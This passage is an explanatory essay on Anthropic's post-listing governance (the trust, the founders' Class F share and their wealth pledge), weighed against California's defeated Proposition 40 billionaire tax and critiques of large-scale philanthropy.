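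Suppose the trust wanted Anthropic to delay a profitable model and the founders didn't. If employees had sided with the committee about the designated seat, the trust could count on three directors at most. The founders could elect three others, so the designated director would have the deciding vote. This is probably what Mowshowitz meant when he wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many employees own a lot of Anthropic stock, so they are not neutral in a dispute between safety and profit, although many also joined because they care about safety.

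In October, one of the trust's board seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter in force just before the listing let the chief executive break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). If that rule still applies, Amodei has the final say whenever those six directors split evenly. The trust can end this situation by filling its seat.

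Shareholders may also be able to abolish the trust, a power that Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch" for a supermajority of investors. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company's charter doesn't let other shareholders override the trust, so loops concludes that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the majority must be, or whether the founders' 50.1% would count toward it.

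If enough founders leave, the Class F share will disappear and the trust will gain power. The board will then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, KSL reported, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic at that point, but he sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Neither the founders nor the trustees answer to the public. Ortutay reported that, according to experts, Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told her that the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

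### Giving away wealth and keeping power

In his January essay, Amodei wrote that people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away their wealth and their power. Under the pledge, the founders would give away 80% of their wealth. They have also given up some power by letting the trust choose most of the board.

But their formal power has increased since the essay. Until the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders elected a third, the investor Yasmin Razavi. The Class F share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering closed, lets the founders elect all three.

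In the founders' defence, Anthropic was about to sell shares to thousands of investors who might care only about the price. Without the special share, those investors could eventually have chosen three directors. It's reasonable to think the founders would use those seats better. But almost anyone with power can make this argument for keeping it, and Amodei's essay sets a harder standard.

The founders could give up more power without handing control of the company to investors. They could set a date for the Class F share to expire, pass its votes to the trust, or agree to vote it in line with the other shareholders on everything except a sale of the company or a change to its mission. They haven't announced plans to do any of these.

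The founders' money also gives them power outside the company. A founder with $4 billion can still fund political campaigns, buy a newspaper or start a think tank. The largest recent example of political spending by billionaires came to $378 million. Such a founder could pay that alone and have more than $3.6 billion left.

### What Amodei and Anthropic propose on taxes

Amodei doesn't think private giving is enough. In June he proposed that if AI permanently reduces demand for workers, the government should consider paying everyone a basic income. He suggested funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*).

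Anthropic published its own policy proposals on the same day. They describe what the government should do at three levels of disruption: 5% unemployment, 10% unemployment, and an "unprecedented" level with no figure attached. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time. For the worst case, the company listed basic income, public investment funds and ways of giving people shares in companies.

These proposals would cost Anthropic and its owners money, which makes them more credible than a general call for fairness. But a higher capital gains tax would miss most of the founders' wealth, because they would owe it only on shares they sold. If Amodei gave away 80% of his stock, raising the rate by ten percentage points would cost him about $400 million if he sold the rest at $83 a share, and nothing if he kept it. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, cites an estimate that untaxed gains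 make up nearly 70% of billionaires' wealth. For the Anthropic founders, the share is well over 90%.

A tax on AI companies would lower Anthropic's expected profits and therefore the value of its shares. The founders would lose wealth whether or not they sold, and so would every other shareholder. If Anthropic could pass the tax on through higher prices, its customers would pay part of it.

Others want the public to own part of the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan for a public fund that would hold AI companies' stock, Huamani reported. President Trump said in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public". A public fund would gain from the companies' future growth, as a charity does when it keeps donated shares, but elected officials would be responsible for it.

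### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' net worth, including shares they hadn't sold. It would have applied to people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, based on their wealth on December 31. The rate covered the whole fortune rather than just the part above $1 billion, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. People with less than $1.1 billion would have paid a lower rate, and real estate and most retirement savings didn't count.

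If Amodei was living in California in January, his tax bill at the offering price would have been about $1 billion, or 5% of the $19.7 billion of stock he had after the offering and about $0.2 billion in cash. At the December 4 morning price of $114.44, he would have owed almost $1.4 billion. The seven founders together would have owed about $7 billion at the offering price, or one-sixteenth of what they have pledged.

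The tax would have been awkward to pay because it was due on April 15, 2027, a month before the founders can sell most of the first shares that come out of lock-up. Amodei could have paid in five yearly instalments, for an extra charge, but the first would have been about $199 million, slightly more than his estimated cash. To raise $1 billion after income taxes, he would have needed to sell roughly $1.6 billion of stock.

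The Tax Foundation, a research group, warned in January that the measure's treatment of voting shares could push founders' rates well above 5%, according to InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank* (2026). That would have been a serious risk for Anthropic's seven co-founders, who together control half the general vote. But the California Budget & Policy Center says the measure would have valued listed stock at its market price, so Anthropic's November listing probably reduced the risk a lot.

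The table compares the tax with the founders' pledge.

| | Founders' pledge | Proposition 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Seven people | Around 250 billionaires |
| Must they pay? | No, and each can cancel | Yes, unless they won in court |
| Who chooses the causes | Each founder | Voters and state lawmakers, with 90% going to health care |
| Rate | 80% | 5%, once |
| Deadline | None | 2027, or five yearly instalments |
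| Amount | $112 billion at $83 a share | About $30 billion to $100 billion |

So the seven founders have promised more than even the tax's supporters expected to raise from all of California's billionaires. A 5% tax would have to recur every year for about 31 years to take 80% of a fortune that didn't otherwise change. If the fortune grew by more than about 5% a year, the tax would never reduce it.

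But a tax can reach many more people. A one-time 5% tax on the richest 0.1% of Americans would raise up to $1.4 trillion, more than 12 times the amount pledged. Unlike Amodei's pledge, it would also apply to billionaires who don't want to give anything away.

### How much the tax would have raised

Economists disagreed about whether California would have gained revenue overall. Supporters of Proposition 40 expected it to raise about $100 billion. In its official analysis, *Proposition 40*, the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) predicted "tens of billions of dollars", followed by a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax as billionaires moved away.

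Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, were much more pessimistic. They estimated that the tax would collect about $30 billion, partly because billionaires who owned nearly 30% of the taxable wealth had already announced that they were leaving. After counting the permanent loss of income tax, they calculated that the measure would leave the state $38.9 billion worse off in the long run. The state lost money in 85% of their simulations.

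The tax's long-run effect on state revenue depends on how much income tax departing billionaires would have paid. Economists convert a permanent yearly loss into a single sum by dividing it by a discount rate. At a rate of 3% after allowing for growth, losing $0.9 billion a year is equivalent to losing $30 billion today, the same amount Jaros and Rauh expected the tax to collect. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected a yearly loss below $1 billion, so on its figures the state would probably have come close to breaking even or done better. Jaros and Rauh's totals imply lost income taxes worth about $69 billion today, or around $2 billion a year at the same rate.

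Jaros and Rauh both work at the Hoover Institution, which the California Budget & Policy Center calls conservative-leaning. The $100 billion estimate came from the people who wrote the measure. The supporters also argued that billionaires who announced a move late in 2025 hadn't changed their legal home in time to avoid the tax. The courts would have had to decide that, and much of the revenue depended on their ruling.

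Most of these problems would be smaller for a national tax. A billionaire can move from California to Texas fairly easily, but Americans owe federal tax wherever they live unless they give up their citizenship. A national wealth tax would face a harder constitutional fight, though.

### What the campaign showed about money in politics

Voters rejected Proposition 40, California's proposed wealth tax, by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Only another statewide vote can undo the ban (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). The health care workers' union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028.

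Opponents of the tax outspent its supporters by more than ten to one. Billionaires put $159 million into the campaign for Proposition 42 alone, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Advertisements presented the measure as protection for ordinary people's pensions and retirement accounts. ABC News reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt were among the large donors against the tax.

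This looks like a good example of what Amodei fears. A few hundred people faced a tax of $30 billion to $100 billion, spent a small fraction of that to defeat it, and won a rule that will make the next attempt harder.

The money may not have decided the result, however. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood of California also opposed the tax, for reasons such as the risk of relying on a one-time tax for costs that continue every year. Newsom had opposed it early on. Washington voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for people with large incomes, in campaigns that cost much less. Voters may be more comfortable with taxing income than wealth, but income taxes collect very little from founders who don't sell their shares.

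### Is philanthropy itself unaccountable power?

Some critics think that large-scale giving makes the concentration of power worse. Donors aren't elected, can't be voted out, and rarely suffer for their bad decisions. The political scientist Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that very large gifts turn private wealth into influence over public life, with help from the tax system. If the Anthropic founders would otherwise have sold their pledged shares at $83, donating them would reduce federal and state tax revenue by as much as $41 billion. The seven founders would decide how to use that money instead of elected officials.

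In *Winners Take All* (2018), Anand Giridharadas makes the related argument that rich people often use generosity to protect the system that made them rich, because a grateful public is less likely to demand higher taxes or stronger regulation. This objection is weaker against Amodei than against most billionaires because he openly supports both. It would become stronger if the founders later cited their giving as an argument against taxing or regulating Anthropic.

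John D. Rockefeller, whose sense of obligation Amodei praises, faced the same suspicion. In 1910 his advisers asked Congress for a national charter for the Rockefeller Foundation. Critics feared it would give a hated businessman permanent influence over public affairs. The advisers offered to cap the foundation's size and let public officials reject its trustees, but the bill still failed. New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 without those limits. Private foundations today still don't need the public's approval for their trustees.

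Donors giving at this scale can do damage. The Gates Foundation spent roughly $2 billion in the 2000s helping American school districts open smaller high schools, and Bill Gates later acknowledged that many of them hadn't improved students' results much. Parents in those districts had no vote on whether he should try this. But he did report the failure and change course, which governments also find difficult.

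Reich himself also defends foundations. Because donors don't have to win elections or make a profit, they can pay for long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. If an experiment works, voters can decide whether to pay for it more widely. A country with many independent donors may also be safer than one where the government funds everything, particularly if the government might misuse AI.

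That defence works better for small foundations than for a $112 billion pledge from seven colleagues. The founders could answer much of the criticism by also giving up control over how the money is spent. For instance, they could give cash directly to poor families or let panels of randomly chosen citizens allocate part of it. They could also give money to the US Treasury, which accepts gifts, although few donors find that appealing and Congress might spend the money badly.

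### The claim that philanthropy is useless

Many people in the technology industry have the opposite complaint. In his essay, Amodei regretted that many wealthy people had come to see philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless", an attitude he called cynical and nihilistic, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*.

Elon Musk has expressed a version of this view. According to a Fortune headline that appeared alongside Garfinkle (2026), *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, Musk said that MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, had "sadly" made the world worse by giving away $26 billion. He has also described his own companies as a form of philanthropy.

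A serious argument for this is that successful companies create a lot of value for people who don't own them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. An investor who is unusually good at finding such companies might do more for the world by funding another one than by giving to a charity that nobody holds to account when it fails.

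But this is mainly an argument for starting companies, and the founders have already started theirs. If Amodei gives his shares away, Anthropic keeps the money it has raised, and its engineers can work just as well for a company that a charity partly owns. The argument applies only if he would otherwise have sold his stock and put the money into new businesses that other investors had overlooked. Companies also do little for people who can't pay, such as families who can't afford a $5 mosquito net.

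Amodei replied that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV and AIDS abroad, have saved tens of millions of lives. That number is plausible, and it refutes the claim that giving is always useless. But he chose two of the best cases, so they don't show that most giving works. PEPFAR is also a government programme, started by President George W. Bush in 2003, so it supports the case for public spending as much as the case for private charity.
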